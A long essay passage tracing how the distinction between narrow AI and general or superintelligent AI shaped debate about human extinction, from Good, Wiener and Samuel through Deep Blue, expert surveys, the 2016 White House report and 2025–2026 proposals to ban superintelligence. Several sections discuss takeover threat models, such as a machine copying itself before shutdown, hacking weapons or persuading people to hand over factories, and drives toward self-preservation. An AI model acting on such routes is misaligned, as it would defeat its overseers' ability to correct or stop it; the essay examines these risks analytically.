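- A program fools half the judges into thinking it is human during a 30-minute conversation.
- A robot goes into an ordinary American house and works out how to make coffee.
- A robot takes classes at a university like any other student and gets a degree.
- AI programs become able to do economically important jobs.

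The essay favoured the last of these, which the AI researcher Nils Nilsson had proposed, but predicted that it would be replaced within twenty years, because experts had chosen bad tests before. Good, for example, had written in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of an ultraintelligent machine. He still treated the two machines as different, as he had in 1965, but he expected the second to follow closely after the first, and Deep Blue showed that he was wrong. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that there is still no generally accepted test.

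### Tim Urban's three steps

Many people outside the field learned these terms from *The AI Revolution*, a long essay that Tim Urban published on his blog, Wait But Why, in January 2015. Urban described three levels of AI. Artificial narrow intelligence specialises in one area, such as chess or filtering spam. Artificial general intelligence is as capable as a human in every area. Artificial superintelligence is much more capable than the best human minds in practically every field.

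Urban's three-part scheme is easy to remember, and it makes clear that people who worry about superintelligence are not worried about chess programs. But it also presents narrow AI as the first step toward general AI and superintelligence. Urban wrote that each new narrow system added a brick to the road there. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had regarded ordinary AI and transhuman AI as entirely different fields.

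Urban's scheme also combines two properties: how many things a system can do and how well it does them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, told Musser that these are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, and a system could be general without being very good at anything. He added that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Goertzel saw the human level as an arbitrary point that machines would pass, but a three-step scheme makes it look like a threshold.

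### Objections to AGI as a goal

The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in machines or in people, and called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". She argued that different problems need different abilities, some of which conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. Her argument counts against a single ability that solves every problem, but some systems can still be narrower than others. A child can learn far more kinds of things than a chess engine can.

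Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that people express their values whenever they define AGI. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so a definition depends on what the people who write it think is worth doing. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which gives less importance to unpaid work. The coffee test requires a robot, while other definitions leave out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not consider such choices mistakes, but they want people to make them openly and with more public involvement.

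The table above supports their point. If its three weights were 1/8, 1/8 and 5/8, the specialist in C would score 0.625 and beat the generalist, whose total would still be 0.525. Legg and Hutter chose their weights on mathematical grounds, but someone still has to decide that simplicity should determine the weights. But no plausible choice of weights would make a chess engine general. Value judgments matter more in deciding how much a system must be able to do to count as an AGI.

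Other critics object to how people use the term. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that it has no precise meaning and that its definitions mainly suit the people and organisations trying to build it. In their view, the promise of AGI helps technology companies attract private and public money while avoiding accountability. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, writes that a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything is a dream, not a technology. These are good reasons to ask what a company means when it promises AGI, but they do not answer Good's argument, which does not depend on the term.

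On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (Thorne, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one. NOAA, a federal agency, must therefore presumably use the new term for its learned weather models, which can only forecast the weather.

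## How did confusing the two hinder debate about human extinction?

That order uses the same term for a weather model and a machine that could outthink everyone alive. Writers who feared human extinction had complained about this kind of confusion for decades. They thought it led people to dismiss the danger because existing machines were so limited, to fear the wrong machines, or to assume that a superhuman mind would be easy to control. Some of the people accused of these three mistakes had better arguments than the writers acknowledged.

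### Judging future machines by present ones

In December 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, lectured in Chicago on the dangers of machines that learn. The journal *Science* published a version of the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, Wiener argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people inferred from this belief that machines would always remain under human control. Wiener thought they were applying assumptions about older machines, which supplied only power, to new ones that could do some thinking.

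Wiener's main evidence was checkers. A simple program gives fixed weights to the factors it evaluates, as Shannon's evaluation function did. A learning program also reviews its past games to find the weights that best fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the final weights, so the program's strategy could surprise him.

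Wiener did not think these programs were more intelligent than people. He expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time. He worried that people might give a machine the wrong goal, and that it might act faster than they could understand what it was doing. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine that had learned nuclear strategy from war games could win by the games' scoring while destroying its own country. It could not be trained on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. Wiener thought the danger would grow as machines improved, because people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and no slave can be completely both.

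Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will", and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). A newspaper of the time reported that IBM experts saw no threat from "electronic brains" (reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*). Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

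Samuel's reply does not address the example of the bottle factory, which can ruin its owner without a will of its own by doing exactly what he asked. A programmer who specifies every rule may also fail to foresee their consequences. Samuel's own program, for example, learned to beat him.

It is less clear that Samuel was judging future machines by present ones. *Arthur Lee Samuel*, a biographical sketch, describes him as realistic about how far researchers were from human-level intelligence, which may have made Wiener's fears seem remote. But his argument applied to all machines, however advanced. After twenty years of progress, in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them, but he still described Wiener's later fears as an "almost paranoid obsession".

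In the same comments, Samuel approvingly quoted Wiener's 1952 view that machines had no purpose of their own and could be dangerous only as embodiments of human stupidity. The bottle factory and the war machine both fit that description. By 1960 the two men disagreed mainly about how much harm such a machine could do before anyone stopped it.

### Taking a chess champion for the first of the robots

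Deep Blue's victory in 1997 led some people to the opposite mistake. In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997) divided the reactions between "alarmists", who saw the machine as the vanguard of an army of superhuman minds, and "deflationists", who saw an overgrown cash register.

He traced the alarmist view to an old belief that intelligence is a single power of reasoning, that chess is the definitive test of it, and that whoever reasons best is entitled to rule. His example was HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which beats an astronaut at chess and later kills members of the crew. HAL uses one general mind to play chess, converse and kill. Anyone who had HAL in mind could easily take a real computer's success at chess as a sign that conversation and killing would follow.

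Van Gelder replied that chess is a formal system, in which the rules define every position and move exactly and nothing outside the board matters. In ordinary life, by contrast, the right answer to "How are you doing?" depends on who is asking, where, and in what tone of voice. He called the ability to handle such situations common sense, and he saw no simple way to adapt Deep Blue's skill to them. Like McDermott, he accepted that Deep Blue had some intelligence, but only within chess.

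Because both camps were arguing about Deep Blue, anyone could answer the alarmists by listing what Deep Blue could not do. IBM quickly did so because it did not want the public to see it as Dr Frankenstein. The list was accurate, but it had no bearing on Good's ultraintelligent machine, which nobody had built. The deflationists still concluded that humanity was safe. Van Gelder himself wrote that machines would remain "subject to our dominion" until researchers solved the problem of common sense. He thought that might take centuries, but programs that could hold an ordinary conversation arrived about 25 years later.

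His essay is weak evidence of how many people were alarmed, because he gave no figures and his main example of the alarmist view was fictional. There is better evidence that people imagine advanced computers as human. In a chapter on the risks of AI, Yudkowsky (2006) described an experiment in which people read stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. When they retold the stories or answered questions, they still tended to treat Uncomp as if it had human limits. Another group, who read matching stories about God, showed the same tendency more strongly.

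The experiment does not show that people expect computers to be hostile, and most serious writers on extinction did not expect hostility either. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that the danger is indifference, and compares a superintelligence to people who destroy an anthill while building a motorway. Critics who refute the idea of a robot uprising have therefore not answered this argument.

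### Picturing a superintelligence as a brilliant student

In his 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky also warned that even people who accept that machines may become far more intelligent than humans can misunderstand what that intelligence would include. They associate "intelligence" with Einstein, or with a starving professor with an IQ of 160, so they imagine a superintelligence as "book-smarts-in-a-box", a machine that is brilliant at chess or abstract mathematics but not at persuading people, predicting their behaviour or making long-term plans.

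Yudkowsky thought that confusing general intelligence with the g factor hindered debate about human extinction. Psychologists derive the g factor from differences between people, and Goertzel was pleased that the name AGI evoked this statistical measure. Yudkowsky used "general intelligence" to mean the much larger difference between people and other animals. He compared the g factor to differences of a few millimetres in height among giants. He put Einstein and the village idiot at almost the same point on a scale that starts with the amoeba. He noted that social skills "reside in the brain, not the liver", so a machine that surpassed people at everything the brain does would surpass them at politics too.

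The confusion matters because a chess genius in a box sounds easy to unplug or shoot. Yudkowsky replied that people who think intelligence is no match for a gun talk "as if guns had grown on trees". Early humans had no impressive claws, teeth or armour, and an observer would have had no hint that the species would one day build tanks.

The history of guns and tanks shows that intelligence can lead to enormous power, but not how quickly a single machine could acquire it. People needed many thousands of years, large populations and much trial and error to get from spears to tanks. A machine could avoid most of that delay if it persuaded people to let it use the factories and weapons they already had. The danger therefore depends heavily on the machine's social skills, which people overlook when they picture it as a brilliant student.

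Yudkowsky illustrated this mistake with hypothetical remarks rather than quotations from opponents, so his chapter does not show how often it affected real arguments.

### Assuming that AI stays a tool

In 2016, when someone asked Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, about AI causing human extinction, he asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. His reply makes sense for a chess engine or a weather model, which does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off, but it mistakenly assumes that a much more capable machine would be just as passive. Vinge had objected to the same assumption when he denied that an ultraintelligent machine would be humanity's tool. Wiener had also pointed out that if a machine works faster than people can follow, they may not realize they should turn it off until it is too late.

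Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, treat Schmidt's remark as part of what they call the checkpoints argument. According to this argument, a superintelligence could destroy humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the economy, let it get access to dangerous weapons and failed to shut it down, and they could stop at each of these points.

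Swoboda and colleagues think that most of these chances to stop the machine would be useless once it existed, because they define a superintelligence as better than people at planning and persuasion too. It could hack into weapons systems, or copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply depends on their definition, since people might still be able to stop a machine that was superhuman at science but ordinary at deception.

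The psychologist Steven Pinker made a different version of the argument. He accepted that one can imagine a malevolent, tamperproof computer, and advised, "don't build one". This advice makes sense only if such a computer would be dangerous, so Pinker was not mistaking it for a tool. Swoboda and colleagues consider the decision whether to build such a system the most promising point to intervene, but they doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in advance or agree to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and no leading laboratory joined it.

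Schmidt had changed his mind by 2023 and called AI an existential risk. But he worried mainly about people misusing it, so he still thought of it largely as a tool. Other writers hoped to ensure that AI would be only a tool by designing "tool AI", which would give people answers or plans without acting on goals of its own.

### How common is the tool assumption among experts?

For a small survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Field found two clusters of respondents, those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" and those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent". People who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that humans could always turn it off and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe.

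| Statement | Share of all who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
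| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

*The last three columns give average answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).*

The three groups gave similar answers about whether advanced AIs would develop a drive to preserve themselves, but differed much more about whether people could turn such machines off. This suggests that many academics and engineers expected to be able to control AI even though they did not imagine it as a passive tool. The comparison is rough because the sample included only about ten safety researchers, or about 9 per cent.

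Field suspected that scepticism came partly from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew the term, 29 per cent thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

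But the connection was weak. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. The opinion could also affect familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

Field also tested whether an explanation would change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. One was an extract in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell summarised the danger, and another was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different texts had similar effects. If confusion were the main obstacle, Russell's extract should have raised concern more than the news article did. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, especially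 for people who have held a view for years.

Some respondents described a new form of the first mistake in their written answers. One complained that people assume the warnings are "talking exclusively about LLMs", the large language models behind today's chatbots. Another offered the correction that such models have no objectives of their own. That would also be true of Deep Blue, and it is little evidence about later machines.

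### Did confusion cause the neglect?

Most of the people who blamed confusion were worried about AI. Eden, who had organised conferences and helped edit a book on the Singularity, wrote that critics often attacked the plots of films instead of the published arguments, and that this had "often derailed the debate". He also blamed the word "singularity", which could refer either to dangerous machines or to people enhancing their own minds. His account is useful because he had invited both sides to answer each other, but we can't tell from it what the critics would have thought if the terms had been clearer.

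Swoboda and colleagues found that both critics and believers used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably. They also separated two routes to extinction that people often confuse. A general machine could pursue goals of its own, or people could cause a disaster through accident or misuse, which may require only a narrow system. Researchers have shown, for example, that a program for designing medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Someone who insists that only general intelligence matters could miss the second route.

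Clearer terms would not have ended every argument, because some popular objections do not depend on mistaking one kind of machine for another. Swoboda and colleagues examined two of these. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. They found little evidence of this, and noted that politicians were still passing laws on current problems such as deepfakes. The second is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human recklessness or malice, so guarding against those is enough. They replied that people may need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which human failings matter most.

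Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tested more directly what divides optimists and pessimists about extinction. They used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and sort each premise into one of five types: a present fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. They found 209 conclusions about extinction and compared optimistic with pessimistic ones in 9,182 pairs. The speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed on what current systems could do, but not on how fast AI would improve or whether people could recover from a failure.

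Koçak and colleagues' method did detect disputes over meaning in the debate about AI companions, where people disagreed much more about definitions, such as what counts as real human connection, than in the debate about extinction. Confused terms are therefore less likely to have been the main source of disagreement about extinction, at least among podcast guests, who know the subject better than most people.

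Some confusion may still have gone unnoticed, because speakers left about 40 per cent of their definitions unstated and the language models had to infer them. If one guest imagines a better chatbot and another imagines Good's machine, they will make different forecasts about "AI", and the difference may look like a disagreement about the future.

Many AI researchers worry more about other things. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports on 3,718 answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" About 3 per cent named existential risk, while 11 per cent named malicious use. The question was only about the greatest worry, so the other 97 per cent may have taken extinction seriously too. One person answered, "Nothing, it's just a software." Another worried about people deploying much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, rather than about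 a rogue machine like HAL. That person distinguished the two kinds of machine and thought the narrow kind was the more pressing problem.

Early AI researchers had other reasons to ignore the danger. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, recalls Herbert Simon's forecast that within twenty years machines would do everything a person can. After such forecasts failed and funding fell, researchers came to see autonomous AI as far off. The subject also had a fanciful reputation. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) introduced it to readers of *Fortune* with Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines. Wiener had added to this reputation by illustrating his warning with a genie and the sorcerer's apprentice.

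Sceptical scientists also had little to examine. Yudkowsky admitted in 2006 that he could find no major works on the subject to cite, and that there was no record of past AI disasters from which to estimate the odds, as there is for asteroids. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* gives another reason, which is that many machine-learning researchers had no firm view about AGI and assumed things would go well until they saw overwhelming evidence otherwise.

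The timing supports these other explanations. Good published his argument in 1965, and a book had distinguished AGI from narrow AI by 2007. Yet it was not until May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that many leading AI scientists signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which made people more concerned about extinction. The scientists signed after using a program that could handle many kinds of problem, although nobody had settled what AGI meant.

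## How did sceptics and governments use the distinction?

Many of the scientists who dismissed the danger before 2023 relied on the difference between a chess program and Good's machine. They argued that only a general AI system could threaten humanity, that every existing system was narrow, and that nobody knew how to make a general one, so the subject could wait. In 2025 and 2026, campaigners and legislators used the same distinction for the opposite purpose, proposing to allow narrow systems and forbid superintelligent ones.

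### The case for waiting

In February 2017 *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, printed two opinion articles against the Singularity. In *AI Dangers*, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) accepted that neural networks had become dramatically better at recognising speech and images. But they argued that the networks learned mostly from examples labelled by people, while most of the world's data is unlabelled. Each network did one specialised task, and none had the loop of self-improvement that Good's argument requires. They judged the probability of a singularity "exceedingly small" for the foreseeable future.

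Dubhashi and Lappin also argued that the fear of superintelligence rested largely on "mere logical possibility", and that many other disasters are logically possible too. They thought scientists understood climate change and gene editing well enough to estimate the danger and plan a response, but that AI was too immature for them to do either. They were more worried about employment, since some reports suggested automation could eliminate up to half of jobs in countries such as Sweden and the United States within a few decades.

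The other article, *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2017), was by Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh. He discussed four celebrated systems: Deep Blue, a self-driving car that won a competition in 2007, IBM's *Jeopardy!* program Watson, and the Go program AlphaGo. None of them could do what the others did. Bundy thought general intelligence was possible in principle but did not expect it soon, because he had lived through too many waves of excitement about AI.

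Bundy thought the real danger was that people trust narrow machines too much. A human Go champion is usually clever in other ways, so people assume a champion program must be too. A hospital might then rely on a diagnostic program for a patient whose disease the program does not cover. Bundy wanted designers to give each system a model of its own limits, so that it could warn its users.

Bundy wrote that narrow machines threaten individuals but not humanity, though he described an exception that could have endangered everyone. Under the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan to shoot down missiles from space, computers would have had to fire within seconds, with no time for a human decision. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for missiles, and only human judgement had prevented retaliation. Bundy and many other computer scientists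 argued that the plan would probably cause the nuclear war it was meant to prevent.

The best-known version of the case for waiting came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded in hundreds of years, he argued, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. As evidence, he cited machine translation programs, which had read nearly all the text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet translated far worse than people. He concluded that people learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

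In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that researchers hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data but could not predict when it would come. He thought fear of killer AI was already causing policymakers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom". Still, Fortune (2016) quoted him as saying that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to be on one.

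### The White House report of 2016

The Obama administration adopted the distinction in October 2016, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council's technology committee described general AI as a "notional future" system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The committee saw a "broad chasm" between general and narrow AI, because each narrow application seemed to need its own methods. It agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and according to the covering letter, it was very unlikely within 20 years.

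The committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy, mainly because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, the committee said, the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on longer-term ones.

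This reasoning works for policies that are useful whether or not the fears are justified. For example, engineers who make a self-driving car safe in unfamiliar traffic learn something about handling the unexpected, which may help make more capable machines safe. But the reasoning does not work for a policy such as pausing development of the most powerful systems, which would be urgent if the fears were justified and a serious mistake if they weren't.

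People on both sides of the argument liked the report. Bundy (2017), in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, wrote that it "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity", although the committee had discussed them for several paragraphs. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the report "very promising" because the committee had recommended research on longer-term capabilities. Bundy complained that the committee had said nothing about teaching the public the difference between narrow and general AI. He thought nobody could debate the Singularity sensibly without understanding that difference.

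Bill Hibbard, who had written software for displaying the results of weather models, thought the committee had badly underestimated AI. The report noted that many people compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) preferred to compare it to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public. He thought the underestimate had led to weak recommendations about openness, and he wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system.

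### Felten's graph of chess ratings

Ed Felten, a computer scientist, was one of the officials who led the group that prepared the report. In January 2018, back at Princeton, he called himself a "Singularity skeptic" in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first of a series of blog posts. In the next post, he used chess to question Good's argument. For more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms had improved exponentially, but the ratings of the best programs had risen in a straight line. If designing machines is like playing chess, large increases in a machine's intelligence would make it only slightly better at designing its successor.

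Felten expressed this as a formula. He supposed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, which amounts to choosing a particular P for Yudkowsky's equation y′ = P(y). Intelligence would then keep growing, reaching a level roughly proportional to *T* × log *T* after a time *T*, but it would not explode. Between *T* = 100 and *T* = 1,000, it would grow about 15-fold, compared with 10-fold for linear growth.

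Some readers replied that a straight line on a graph of chess ratings represents exponential improvement, as Felten acknowledged in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent of the points, or 1.8 for each point the opponent scores. The ratio rises to about 3.2 to 1 with a 200-point lead and 10 to 1 with a 400-point lead. A program whose rating rises steadily therefore multiplies its advantage over a fixed opponent. Whether chess shows diminishing returns depends on whether one counts rating points or this ratio, and neither is obviously the right measure of intelligence.

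Felten admitted that nobody could know whether designing machines was like chess, but he thought the comparison plausible and put the burden of proof on people who predicted an intelligence explosion. That is a fair answer to Good, who had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a government needs much less than proof to decide whether to prepare for one.

### Why a distant danger might need early work

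One could accept nearly everything the sceptics said about existing machines and still reject their conclusion. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015) that researchers had made surprisingly little progress towards general intelligence, and that an intelligence explosion conflicted with what was known about the limits of computation. But they urged computer scientists to study how people might lose control of AI, even if the risk was very small and far off.

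In 2019, Russell replied directly to Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers discovered that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. If general AI were 30 years away, people could wait 20 years if the safety work took 10, but they would have to start at once if it took 30. Nobody knew how long the work would take.

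Russell also rejected the comparison with Mars, because companies and governments were already spending heavily on more capable AI, while nobody was moving billions of people to Mars. He thought AI development was more like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

This does not fully answer Ng, who had also said that he did not know how to work productively on the problem. It is hard to design safeguards for a machine when nobody knows how it will work. But researchers had begun to find useful problems to study in existing systems. Even Dubhashi and Lappin praised recent work that based safety concerns on real machine-learning research.

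The sceptics' estimates of the delay were also uncertain. In a letter to *Communications of the ACM*, "Address the Consequences of AI in Advance", Martin Smith wrote that computer science might be just one conceptual breakthrough away from general intelligence, and that nobody knew whether the breakthrough would come the next day or in ten years. Dubhashi and Lappin had themselves written that AI advances in irregular and often unexpected spurts. This irregularity is as good a reason to distrust a forecast that nothing important will happen for decades as it is to distrust Kurzweil's smooth curves.

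### What happened to the forecasts

By the end of 2026, several of the sceptics' descriptions of AI were out of date.

| Description | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Programs translate far worse than people (Splinter's interview with Ng) | Language models translate fluently between many languages |
| Learning from unlabelled data awaits a breakthrough (Ng) | Language models learn mainly from unlabelled text |
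| Advances have all been in narrow tasks (Dubhashi and Lappin) | A single model can converse, write software and prove new theorems |
| No algorithm improves itself in Good's sense (Dubhashi and Lappin) | AI does a growing share of AI research, alongside people |
| General AI is very unlikely within 20 years (National Science and Technology Council) | The 20 years end in 2036 |

Researchers had told the White House committee what to look for as general AI approached. Some expected one system to handle broader and less structured tasks, such as all the routine cleaning in a house. Others expected a single method to replace several separate ones. The technical challenge they mentioned most often was transferring learning between tasks, so that a program trained to translate English into Spanish could more quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. By 2026, language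 models could do all of those language tasks and one general method had replaced many specialised ones, but progress on housework was slower.

The committee's forecast for 2036 may still prove right, partly because people disagree about what would count as general AI. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy website Daily Nous, one commenter argued that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and that language models cannot. But the committee stated its forecast more firmly than its evidence supported. Its footnotes gave expert estimates for general AI ranging from 2030 to centuries away, and cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

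In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that sceptics and believers disagree less about the technology than about how technology develops over time. Bundy's article fits this account, since he relied on his memory of earlier disappointments as well as on what programs could do. Fisher and Severini also quote Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told Congress in 2024 that people in policy discussions often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy. She said the engineers at large technology companies were pursuing it as an entirely serious goal.

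### Allowing only narrow systems

Roman Yampolskiy, one of the pessimists in the podcast study, uses the distinction to decide what people should build. He calls a system domain-specific if it would need a redesign to work in another domain. Deep Blue can't learn to sort mail however often someone demonstrates it, whereas a person can learn to cook, drive or look after children. Yampolskiy believes that domain-specific systems can provide most of the conceivable benefits of AI, so people have little reason to accept the dangers of AGI. His proposal resembles Holden Karnofsky's idea of tool AI, but it depends on how many things a system can do rather than whether it pursues goals.

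The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence made a similar proposal in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The institute said the signatories still wanted controllable tools for specific problems in fields such as health, energy and education. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, distinguished "smarter tools" from systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, a description very close to the definition Good gave in 1965.

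Legislators took up the idea the following year. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in the US Congress on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), in Roll Call, described the sponsors as drawing a line at one type of AI. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

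According to Cappelletti, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Without Good's word "all", the first part does not exclude calculators. The second part is closer to the reason for the ban, because it concerns what a system could do to people, but it is harder to test safely.

A rule that allows narrow systems could also permit a system that specialises in AI research, which might start an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy's definition also leaves some cases unclear. For example, the weather model Aurora learned to forecast ocean waves after further training, and someone would have to decide whether such training counts as redesign.

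Other researchers prefer specialised systems because they expect them to perform better. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun (2026), argue that even people are not truly general and that AI should aim for superhuman performance through specialisation. But they want systems that can learn new specialities, and Yampolskiy's definition would exclude such systems.

### The European Union's definition

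The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also separates general systems from narrow ones. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission suggests two signs of such a model: training that used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the ability to generate language, images or video. The guidelines include a chess-playing model and a weather-modelling one as examples that fall outside the definition.

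The Commission excludes chess engines and weather models, as the early Singularity writers did, but for a different reason. A company that builds a general-purpose model may not know how its customers will use it, and the customers may not know how it works, so the Act makes the company give customers information about the model. A model can meet the definition even if it is worse than people at everything it does and cannot improve its own design, so it may be very far from Good's ultraintelligent machine.

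The Act's stricter rules for models with "systemic risk" come closer to the early writers' concerns. Its preamble mentions the risk that models might copy themselves or train other models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but this threshold measures computing power, which Vinge distinguished from intelligence. Regulators use it because they can count operations before anyone knows what a model can do.

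## Was the line as sharp as its authors claimed?

The European Commission can leave chess engines and weather models out of its definition without deciding what general intelligence is. The early Singularity writers went further and treated general intelligence as a real ability that a machine could have to a far greater degree than people do. Many of them also assumed that such a machine would pursue goals and improve itself. Critics, including some who took the danger from such machines seriously, have questioned each of these ideas.

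### Does general intelligence exist?

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early designs of digital money, argued that the idea of general intelligence conflicts with how a modern economy works. People have handed mental work to machines piece by piece for centuries, starting with arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each of these skills had its own period of very fast growth, but intelligence in general did not. Even if someone built a general machine, Szabo expected specialised machines to beat it easily in the market.

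Human specialists, however, depend on a general ability to learn. An accountant and a typesetter could each have learned the other's trade, and the typesetter can retrain if typesetting disappears, but a calculator can't learn a new job. Szabo's objection is stronger against the idea that one machine would do every job by itself. A general machine might instead write a specialised program for each job and use it as people use calculators.

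In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly made a broader case against treating intelligence as a single faculty. He argued that it is a mixture of many abilities, and that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus along one line. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He saw human intelligence as one specialised mixture among many, suited to surviving on this planet. He also thought that minds obey the engineer's rule that no design can be the best at everything, so a machine that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. Machines as a group outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

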